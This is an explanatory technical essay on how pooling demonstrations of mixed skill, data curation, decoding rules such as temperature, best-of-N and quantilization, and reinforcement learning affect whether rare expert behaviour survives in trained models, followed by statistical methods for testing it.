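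Tang and colleagues took robot policies trained by ordinary behaviour cloning and left them unchanged. They used the weights to emphasise better actions when training a small additional network, which adjusts the random input from which the policy generates its movements. Average success on 12 simulated tasks rose from 58.4% to 65.4%. On five real-robot tasks, each with 70 human demonstrations, successes rose from 45 to 65 out of 100.

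On four of the simulated tasks, the researchers tested whether the weights themselves produced the gain. The full method scored 62.2%. Using equal weights lowered the score by 6.3 points, and shuffling the weights among the actions lowered it by 6.9, which removed essentially all of the gain. Keeping only the better half of the actions lowered it by 2.0 points, so dropping records worked nearly as well as weighting them.

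The weighting was much weaker than a rare minority of experts would need. In datasets that were half clean and half deliberately corrupted, clean actions received about 2.3 times the weight of corrupted ones. If experts supplied 5% of the decisions, the same factor would raise their share of the weight to only 11%, well short of the 45.5% needed to make B the top choice.

The method also relies on a second network, trained on the same data, to estimate the advantages. If few people chose B, this network has few outcomes from which to learn that B is good. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can emphasise only behaviour already in the demonstrations.

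### Aiming to beat the demonstrators

These methods all copy demonstrators, but a developer can instead aim for a policy that does better than each of them. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions often *satisfice*, settling for a result they find acceptable instead of seeking the best one. If so, a demonstration shows what its maker would accept, and a policy at least as good as the demonstration in every respect should be acceptable too.

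The developer lists several costs, such as a spacecraft's distance from its landing pad and how fast it is spinning. *Subdominance* measures how far the policy's attempt ξ is from beating a demonstration ξ̃ on every cost by some margin:

subdom(ξ, ξ̃) = Σₖ max(0, αₖ[fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)] + 1).

Here fₖ is the k-th cost, and 1/αₖ is the margin by which the policy should improve on it. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to reduce the average subdominance over all demonstrations.

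A demonstration stops influencing the policy once the policy beats it by the margin, which protects a skilled minority. Suppose performance is measured only by landing time, the margin is 2 seconds, 19 novices take 30 seconds and one expert takes 12. A policy that copied the average would take about 29 seconds. Under subdominance, the novices stop influencing the policy once it takes less than 28 seconds. The expert's demonstration, only 5% of the data, is then the sole influence and keeps pushing the time down until it reaches 10 seconds.

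Shah and colleagues tested the new method on a lunar-landing game, using demonstrations from non-expert people playing with a game controller. The demonstrations scored 173 on average and 303 at best. The main version of the method scored 193, which is above the average demonstration but far below the best. Behaviour cloning scored −75, and the other existing methods scored between −569 and −197. Several other versions of the new method also did badly, scoring between −487 and 6.

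With computer-generated demonstrations, the main version of the method beat the average demonstrator on all five tasks, though an existing method that learns from ranked demonstrations did much better on one of them. The researchers also removed the best or worst 10% to 40% of the demonstrations. As the remaining data got worse, their method usually held up better than the two it was compared with.

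The developer has to know which quantities are costs, and the policy needs a safe place to practise. The method also treats each cost separately, so a reckless pilot who lands very quickly and crashes would still set the standard for speed. This is less of a problem if the costs include crashing, but the policy may then have to compromise between the fastest demonstration and the safest.

### Small curated sets for language models

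In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. In tests on a smaller model, filtering answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for quality improved the results, but using 16 times as many filtered answers did not clearly improve them further.

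Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. If that is right, a small expert dataset can bring out expert behaviour that the model has already learned from mixed data, but is much less likely to supply expert behaviour that the model did not learn in pretraining.

For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, from a pool of 59,000 based on quality, difficulty and variety. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this selection scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 53% after training on the whole pool and 37% after training on 1,000 random solutions. The competition had only 30 questions, so these scores represent 15, 16 and 11 correct answers.

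Training on a small, selected dataset worked nearly as well as training on the full one. The solutions all came from a single AI model, so the researchers were choosing among questions more than among people of different skill. The full dataset would probably have done worse if most of its answers had been mediocre.

### What curation can remove

Selecting only cases with good results can remove the hardest ones from the data. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and people succeed in 80% of them, while the other 10% are hard and people succeed in 10% of them. If a developer keeps only the successes, hard cases fall from 10% of the data to 1.4%. A doctor who takes the most difficult patients may also have worse results than colleagues and so drop out of the data. Comparing each decision with what usually happens in similar cases, as advantage estimates do, reduces this problem if the records show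 how difficult each case was.

Flawless demonstrations also contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. A policy that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps will make at least one in 63% of 100-step episodes. Sojib and colleagues argue that non-expert demonstrations are useful partly because they show recoveries and cover a wider range of situations. This is a reason to score individual actions rather than whole demonstrations. ReTVL can reduce the weight of a failed grasp and keep the correction that followed, whereas a filter on whole demonstrations has to keep or remove both.

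The most serious risk for rare experts is a quality score that reflects what most people do. In the running example, suppose a developer scores decisions with the reward model fitted earlier to everyone's comparisons, which ranks A above B, and suppose C scores below B. A makes up 67% of the records, so keeping the top-scoring half leaves only A. This removes B, the best action, which ordinary training would have kept at its full 9% share.

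Scores based on outcomes are less vulnerable, because B succeeds more often than A even when few people choose it. Keeping only successful decisions roughly doubles B's share, to 19%, just as conditioning a model on success did. A developer without outcome data could have a specialist check some of the unusual records that the filter would delete, since these will include both the blunders and the experts' decisions.

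## Turning a trained model's probabilities into decisions

Selecting and weighting records changes the probabilities a model learns. A separately chosen rule then turns those probabilities into decisions, and this step often discards rare expert behaviour that training has kept.

### Temperature and best-of-N

The simplest rule is to sample each action with the probability that the model gives it. In the running example, a model trained with log loss then plays the best action, B, 9.15% of the time. Many systems instead sample at a lower *temperature*, T, which replaces the model's probabilities with

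π_T(a) ∝ π(a)^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which cuts B's probability to 1.6%. At T = 0 the model always plays A, the mediocre action.

*Best-of-N* draws N answers and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. If each answer is B with probability p, a perfect scorer picks B with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is B. The table shows the results for the success rates assumed earlier (90% for B, 50% for A and 10% for the blunder, C).

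| Decision rule | Plays B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, T = 1 | 9.15% | 44% |
| One sample, T = 0.5 | 1.6% | 46% |
| Most probable action, T = 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Best of 10, T = 1 | 62% | 75% |
| Best of 25, T = 1 | 91% | 86% |
| Best of 25, T = 0.5 | 34% | 63% |

At temperature zero the model never chooses B, the best action, but it succeeds more often than with plain sampling because it never blunders. A developer who tracks only the average success rate will therefore see an improvement as B disappears. Lowering the temperature also makes best-of-N less effective, because that method needs varied samples. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the chance of finding B in ten samples from 62% to 88%, although a high temperature also produces more nonsense in long texts.

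A real scorer makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every B but also accepts one in ten of the other answers at random, and the system picks at random from the accepted answers. Only about half of the accepted answers will be B, however many samples the system draws. Best-of-ten using the reward model fitted earlier to everyone's comparisons would almost never return B, because that model ranks A above B and ten samples almost always include an A.

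Long answers require several good decisions in a row. If an answer has five steps, a model that samples each step independently from the crowd's choices will choose B at all five about once in 156,000 attempts. A model that has learned that a single person usually writes the whole answer will do so about once in 38 attempts, because experts write 5% of the answers and choose B at all five steps 53% of the time. Best-of-N depends on such differences, since a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for it to succeed, as Chen and colleagues prove.

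### When a vote beats the voters

A low temperature can help because it works like a majority vote, which can cancel out individual mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study when this lets a model outperform everyone who supplied its data. They assume unlimited data, a fully flexible model and demonstrators who contribute equally in every situation. Plain sampling then cannot beat the best demonstrator, because the model's average reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards. They prove that a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does.

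Suppose one person chooses the right action 45% of the time and otherwise makes a particular mistake. A second person is also right 45% of the time but makes a different mistake. The pooled data contain the right action 45% of the time and each mistake 27.5%, so the most probable action is always right, although both people are usually wrong. Data from one careless person can also be enough to identify the best action. Someone who picks at random among ten actions 90% of the time, and otherwise picks the best one, chooses the best action 19% of the time and each of the others 9%.

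To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the written moves of Lichess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models received neither the players' ratings nor the board position. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than the players it learned from. In a blog post on the same work, Zhang and Malach (2024) report a similar effect in the weakest Maia model, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

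Lowering the temperature helped mainly by avoiding serious errors. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this increase came from large gains in a small number of positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players probably share more of their weaknesses, such as plans that none of them can see. Consistent with this explanation, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits.

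This explanation is plausible, but three datasets are not much evidence, and variety in people's moves does not show that their mistakes are independent. All three models ended up near 1500, so the small network itself could also be the limit. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results concern removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

The right answer can win such a vote with a small share of the data. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 simulated sources. For a typical fact, about 20 sources were right and 80 were wrong. The right answer still usually won because each wrong source had replaced part of the fact with a random alternative of the same type, such as another person or country, so few of the 80 agreed with one another. If 30 of them had given the same wrong answer, that answer would have won.

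### Statistical models of human judges

Psychologists found a similar effect in linear models of human judgement. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' predictions at 0.31. Robyn Dawes reported a comparable result for university admissions in 1971. A committee's ratings of applicants correlated with the students' later performance at 0.19, and the predictions of a linear model of the committee at 0.25.

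The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently because they get tired or distracted, and a formula fitted to their judgements averages this out. The *lens model equation* makes the comparison exact:

- Judge's accuracy = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)
- Accuracy of the model of the judge = G Rₑ

Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge, and Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so it is positive when the judge's departures from the first formula contain real knowledge.

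If G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.6 and Rₛ = 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.48. If the judge's departures from the model are pure noise, C is zero and the judge's accuracy is 0.38. The judge does better than the model once C exceeds 0.2. Colin Camerer argued in 1981 that the conditions favouring the model are quite general, and in most studies judges' departures from the model contained little useful knowledge.

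The main exception is a rare but informative cue. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula. Broken legs are too rare to influence a linear fit much, even if the records mention them. An expert's skill may consist largely of recognising such cases. If so, a model of the expert keeps only the routine part of the judgement.

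### When the most common action is the right one

Like the noise-robust training described earlier, low temperature helps if the right action is the most common one in that situation and harms otherwise. In the running example, the experts' choice is not the most common action, so low temperature removes it.

Whether a vote helps can vary between situations within one dataset. Most club players avoid leaving their queen undefended, so a vote corrects the few who forget. Far fewer would find a quiet sacrifice that wins ten moves later, and a vote removes it. Voting helped Zhang and colleagues' model overall because the first kind of position mattered more at its level, but even near temperature zero the model missed Stockfish's top move about 70% of the time.

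A probability of 0.67 may mean that two thirds of people know the answer or that two thirds share a mistake, and a developer can't tell which from the probability alone. A developer with no scorer may still be right to choose a low temperature, because it reduces scattered errors. With a reliable scorer, it makes more sense to preserve the variety in the model's answers and use the scorer to choose among them.

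### Allowing more than one answer

Returning several answers also changes how much data a model needs. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) extends the theory of Joshi and colleagues described earlier. As before, the true reward is assumed only to be one of N candidates, but the learner now returns k answers and is judged by the best one. The aim is to come within ε of a demonstrator's average reward for a single answer.

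When the demonstrator may be far from optimal, a learner that returns one answer can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. If the learner returns two or more answers, on the order of 1/ε is enough, so making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many.

Chakraborty and Ma illustrate the difference with two actions, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator chooses the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% if ε = 0.01. A learner that must return one answer has to work out which action is slightly more common. If it counts how often each appears, it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the correct one with 95% confidence. With ε = 0.001, it needs about 170,000. A learner that may return two answers can return both a and b, so its answers always include the correct one, and it needs no demonstrations.

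In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's shortfall after m demonstrations is at most

3 log N/(m log k) + (3 log(1/δ) + 1)/m.

With a million candidate rewards, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.07 for two answers and 0.03 for ten. The benefit of using more than two answers can disappear if one policy must do well under every candidate reward at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

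For pooled data this still guarantees only a match with the crowd's average, but giving several answers can include the experts' choice more often. In the earlier example, where a learner allowed one answer had to reproduce the crowd's mixture, a learner allowed two could always return A and alternate between B and C as the second, which would include B half the time. The user must then be able to recognise the better answer.

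### Quantilization

A scorer may be accurate on ordinary actions and badly wrong about strange ones. Choosing the highest-scoring action from a very large set therefore tends to select one that the scorer has overrated. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization* to limit this risk. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of human-like actions, such as an imitation model's, and samples from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution. A developer could approximate this with q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 actions from the model and choosing at random among the 100 with the highest scores.

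In the running example, a quantilizer with a perfect scorer and q = 0.1 plays B 91.5% of the time, because the top tenth of the distribution contains all of B's 9.15% and A fills the remaining 0.85%.

Quantilization never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_human-like[c].

If one human-like action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore chooses a disastrous action at most once in 100,000 decisions. This holds even if the scorer gives disasters the highest score, because the proof assumes nothing about the scorer. Best-of-N is similarly limited to multiplying an action's probability by at most N. Best-of-ten therefore has the same tenfold limit, but it plays B only 62% of the time.

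The protection weakens as expertise becomes rarer. A quantilizer plays B almost every time only if q is about as small as B's share of the distribution. If B made up only 0.05% of human-like behaviour, the developer would need q = 0.0005, and the expected harm could be 2,000 times that of ordinary behaviour. The protection also depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If 5% of the answers in the data are lies and the scorer wrongly ranks them highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will choose a lie every time.

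### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Best-of-N and quantilization leave the model unchanged, so the user must generate many samples for every decision. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) instead trains the model to produce high-scoring answers on the first attempt. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from automatically checking the final answer or running software tests. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, then raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

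Training with an accurate reward can make a minority answer the most likely one. With the success rates above as rewards and the earlier KL penalty set at λ = 0.1, the best policy raises B from 9% to 88%. But training can only reinforce B if B is sampled. A group of eight samples includes at least one B 54% of the time, but would include an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 less than 0.1% of the time. If every answer in a group fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from on that question.

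Researchers disagree about whether RL only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce or also adds new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

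Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had occasionally solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They conclude that RL raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce, but lost some of the rarer ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

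RL may do more than amplify answers that were already probable under the original model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharpening the original model's probabilities could work as well as RL. On 120 problems from a mathematics competition, RL had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. A sharpening method that favoured whole answers with high probability under the original model brought no consistent gain on the same problems.

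They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Forcing each answer to begin with "Alright", as the RL model's answers did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. RL had evidently changed a few important choices rather than the model's general ability to write mathematics. The combined system also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts compared with 61.4% for the RL model. However, it had to run both models at every step.

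The strongest evidence that RL can give a model new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model first learned separate operations on strings of text. It then learned to combine them in ways it had never seen when trained with RL, but not when trained on the same data with next-token prediction. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that after long RL training on varied tasks, a model solved problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

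In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, a task in which they could check every step of its solutions. They then gave it problems too long to solve this way within the space allowed. The original model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one step.

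Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model on its own successful solutions. It improved quickly, then stalled, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Copying a successful solution reinforces every step in it, including wrong steps that did not affect the result. RL also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are more common in the failures. A developer who keeps only the successful records when curating human data could run into the same problem.

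Results for models that use tools are less clear. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a model to answer questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the RL model solved five that the original model did not, and failed on one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of capability. But on mathematics problems, where they expected no effect, each model solved three that the other did not, so a difference of five to one could easily be chance. A model that answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts will also fail all 64 about half the time, so the question will wrongly appear impossible for it.

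The two sides may disagree partly because their models had different starting points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that RL increased success within 128 attempts only on problems somewhat harder than those in pretraining, and most reliably when it trained on problems the model could only occasionally solve. They also varied how often pretraining included simple problems in a second, unfamiliar setting. RL could build on these to solve much harder problems in that setting when they made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1%. The models had only 100 million parameters, so these percentages probably do not carry over to larger ones, but the result suggests that a behaviour can be too rare in the pretraining data for RL to build on.

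Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar threshold in three small models that could each perform two string operations almost perfectly. None solved any of the test problems that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts. RL did not help two of the models but raised the third's accuracy to 48%. Before RL began, the third model had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave RL something to reward. When Qu first showed one of the other models 100 worked examples that combined the operations, its accuracy rose to 6%, and RL then raised it to 45%.

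Developers can sometimes get a model to its first successes without expert examples. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that adding easier problems to the training set let a model eventually solve a task it had never solved at the start. More elaborate RL methods failed on the same task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) instead began by giving partial credit to programs that passed some of their tests, then gave credit only to programs that passed all of them. After the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all the problems.

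The experiment most relevant to data from demonstrators of mixed skill is in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned a model on solutions to two types of problem. Each of two methods suited only one type, but the method used in each solution was chosen at random. The model copied this mixture and was right about 80% of the time. RL on harder problems then taught it to match the method to the problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, but they count learning to combine known steps as improving an existing method. Their disagreement with Yuan and colleagues is therefore partly about what counts as new.

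This is a reason to keep a minority's methods in the training data even when the model seldom uses them, since the model can learn where they work in later training. But in this experiment the two methods were equally common, and an automatic check showed which answers were right. Many decisions in medicine or management have no such check, so developers may have to base the reward on people's judgements. If those judgements mostly favour A, as in the earlier comparisons, the same kind of training will almost eliminate B.

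## Testing whether expert behaviour survived training

Training, curation and sampling can each remove rare expert behaviour while barely changing a model's average test scores. In the running example, compare a model that learned the whole mixture with one that ignored the experts and copied typical people. Both rank A, the mediocre action, first, so both match 67% of the pooled records. Their log losses on those records are also close:

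- Mixture: −0.670 ln 0.670 − 0.0915 ln 0.0915 − 0.2385 ln 0.2385 = 0.829
- Typical people only: −0.670 ln 0.70 − 0.0915 ln 0.05 − 0.2385 ln 0.25 = 0.844

On the experts' decisions alone, the gap grows from 0.015 to 0.53:

- Mixture: −0.10 ln 0.670 − 0.88 ln 0.0915 − 0.02 ln 0.2385 = 2.17
- Typical people only: −0.10 ln 0.70 − 0.88 ln 0.05 − 0.02 ln 0.25 = 2.70

This gap is hard to see in the pooled average because experts supply only 5% of the records and the second model predicts the other 95% slightly better (0.746 against 0.758). A developer would need about 620 pooled records before the expected gap exceeded its margin of error, whereas ten expert decisions would usually be enough to see it.

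The best decision-maker can get the worst score on records pooled from people of mixed skill. A model that copied only the experts would match 9% of the decisions in the pooled records, with a log loss of 2.49.

Chess models show a milder version of this. In their tests of Maia-2, Tang and colleagues averaged accuracy over three groups of players, which they call Skilled, Advanced and Master. Two of the older Maia models, built for ratings of 1500 and 1900, averaged 51.4% and 51.3%, but on Master players' moves the 1500 model scored 50.8% and the 1900 model scored 53.2%.

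### A test procedure

A developer can test for the loss directly, provided the preparation starts before training:

1. Fix the quality measure, including any time limit and who or what will apply it.
2. Set aside expert decisions, and a second test set of situations in which experts and others usually differ.
3. Train the main model on the mixed data. Train reference models on the experts' records only, on a random sample of the same size, and on everything except the experts' records.
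4. Report each model's log loss, top-choice accuracy and pass@N on the two test sets, separately from the pooled results.
5. If the model takes a skill label, repeat step 4 with the label changed.
6. Fine-tune the main model briefly on a few expert decisions and test it on other situations.

The second test set matters because experts and others often agree. If they behaved alike in nine situations out of ten, the gap of 0.53 would shrink to 0.05. The developer should use the training data to choose the situations, for instance those where a model of the experts and a model of everyone else have different top choices. Selecting surprising decisions from the test data instead would include the experts' mistakes along with their best ideas, and even a perfectly accurate model would score badly on them.

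With unlimited data, the running example gives these results:

| Training data | Log loss, all records | Log loss, expert decisions | Top choice matches experts | B within ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except experts' records | 0.84 | 2.70 | 10% | 40% |
| All records | 0.83 | 2.17 | 10% | 62% |
| Experts' records only | 2.49 | 0.42 | 88% | nearly 100% |

The difference between the first two rows measures what the main model learned from the experts, and the difference between the last two measures what was lost by pooling. The expert-only model has far fewer records to learn from and may do badly for that reason alone. The model trained on the random sample shows how well a model can do with so little data, so any advantage the expert-only model has over it comes from the experts' decisions.

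A random sample is also a useful check on curation. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned language models on worked solutions before RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than training on random ones but left the models significantly worse after RL. In one set of experiments, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. A developer who plans further training should therefore repeat the test after each stage.

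To estimate pass@N, the developer draws n samples, at least as many as N, and counts the number c that are correct. The standard estimate is

pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. If B, the best action, appears four times in 50 samples, the estimated pass@10 is 60%.

This figure means little without a comparison with chance. Choosing at random among the three actions would produce B at least once in ten samples 98% of the time, more often than the model that learned the mixture. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a language model "solved" every one of a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers when allowed 8,192 attempts.

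They propose also reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. Pass@N is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

pass@N = ∫₀¹ N(1 − τ)^(N−1) Cover@τ dτ.

For large N, nearly all the weight falls on thresholds close to zero, where lucky guesses count. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the original model in their tests got at least a fifth of its attempts right on 14.9% of problems, but at least four fifths right on only 1.1%. After RL with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. A developer testing for a rare behaviour needs a lower threshold than these, because a model that kept B at its exact share of 9.15% would fail even at τ = 0.2.

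Changing the skill label tests whether the model uses it. In the running example, with accurate labels, the log loss on expert decisions would be 0.42 under the expert label and 2.70 under the typical label. If the loss is the same under both labels, the model isn't using the label.

The fine-tuning test helps to show whether the model lacks a behaviour or has it but fails to select it. Jiao and colleagues, for example, recovered strong chess moves by retraining only an output layer. Fine-tuning can also teach something new, so the developer should fine-tune the reference model, which never saw the experts' records, on the same examples. If the main model needs far fewer examples to reach the same accuracy on new situations, it probably kept some of the experts' behaviour. If both learn equally fast, the test gives no evidence that it did.

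### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a developer samples one decision in each of n test cases and finds the expert behaviour in a proportion p̂ of them, say 5%. The usual 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small samples and rare events. If the behaviour never appears, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a behaviour with a true rate of 5%, an interval from 100 cases contains that rate about 88% of the time.

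Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a behaviour with a true rate of 5% is right about 97% of the time with 100 cases. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Test cases | Times the behaviour appears | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
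| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% |

The number of test cases needed depends on what the developer wants to rule out. To show that a behaviour with a true rate of 5% has not fallen to half that rate, the lower confidence limit must exceed 2.5%. A test with 200 cases would meet this standard only about 55% of the time, and one with 500 cases about 87% of the time. Finding no examples in a small test is weak evidence that the behaviour has been lost, since a model with a true rate of 5% would produce none in 59 cases almost 5% of the time.

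Sampling the same cases repeatedly is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it can't replace them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If ρ is the model's success rate on a particular case, then with M cases and n attempts at each, the variance of the average is

[Var(ρ) + E(ρ(1 − ρ))/n] / M.

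More attempts per case reduce only the second term. If a model shows the behaviour in 5% of attempts at every case, 100 cases with ten attempts each give the same standard error as 1,000 cases with one attempt each, 0.7 percentage points. If it instead always shows the behaviour in 5% of cases and never in the rest, the standard error for the 100 cases stays at 2.2 points however many attempts are made. Several decisions from one person or one game also carry less information than the same number of independent decisions.

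Expert decisions may also be scarce in the test set. If experts supply 5% of the records, a random test set needs 2,000 records to include about 100 of their decisions. Setting aside extra expert records for testing is more efficient, but it leaves fewer of them for training.

### Comparing several groups

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a model works for every kind of patient. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) examined models that interpret heart scans. The intervals for one accuracy measure were 21 percentage points wide for white patients. For other groups they were 67 to 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible value.

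*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply as groups became more specific. For example, a developer who wants results for expert cardiologists treating rare conditions in older patients may have only a handful of cases.

Testing many groups also produces false positives. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such analyses, therefore recommends confidence intervals and tests that account for the number of groups. It also warns that some standard measures cannot fairly compare groups when the outcome is more common in one than in another. For expert behaviour, it is safest to name one or two main comparisons before training and treat the rest as exploratory.

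A model can do well on every labelled group and still do badly on a group that nobody labelled. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes this point about training methods that minimise the worst loss among known groups, which don't directly control the loss on an omitted group. Likewise, a model could score well on both "experts" and "others" even if it had lost the behaviour of a few specialists within the expert group.

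### Choosing a checkpoint by coverage

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep one. They often choose the one with the lowest log loss on held-out data, but log loss is often a poor guide to how accurate a model's answers are. For the language-model agents fine-tuned in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), choosing by log loss would have lowered single-attempt success by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with the best checkpoint.

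*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared rules for choosing a checkpoint over 60 training runs on mathematics. Choosing by log loss lowered accuracy by 0.70 points compared with keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers raised it by 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. A third rule picked the checkpoint that most often agreed with the others, and its gain of 0.15 points was also too small to distinguish from zero. That rule seems risky for rare behaviour, because it penalises a checkpoint for giving an unusual answer.

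Log loss may be more useful when RL will follow. Kang and colleagues found that training for more epochs (passes through the same data) could raise a model's scores but leave it worse after RL, and that a rise in held-out loss predicted this. Pass@N with a large N also predicted the final results better than average accuracy did.

The tournament that Chen and colleagues propose, described earlier, selects for rare behaviour more directly. Nobody can compute a model's true coverage profile from records alone, because it depends on the unknown probabilities behind them. The tournament instead compares each checkpoint with every other checkpoint on held-out records. For each comparison, it calculates the fraction of records to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these fractions, and the checkpoint with the lowest score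 wins.

In the earlier example of two rules that a model can't tell apart, suppose an early checkpoint gives each rule a probability of 0.5 and a later one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, matching how often each is correct. On the rarer problems, the early checkpoint gives the right answer five times as much probability as the later one. With N = 5, the later checkpoint's largest fraction is therefore 10%. The early checkpoint's is zero, because the later one never gives the right answer more than 1.8 times as much probability. The tournament keeps the early checkpoint, although its log loss is higher.

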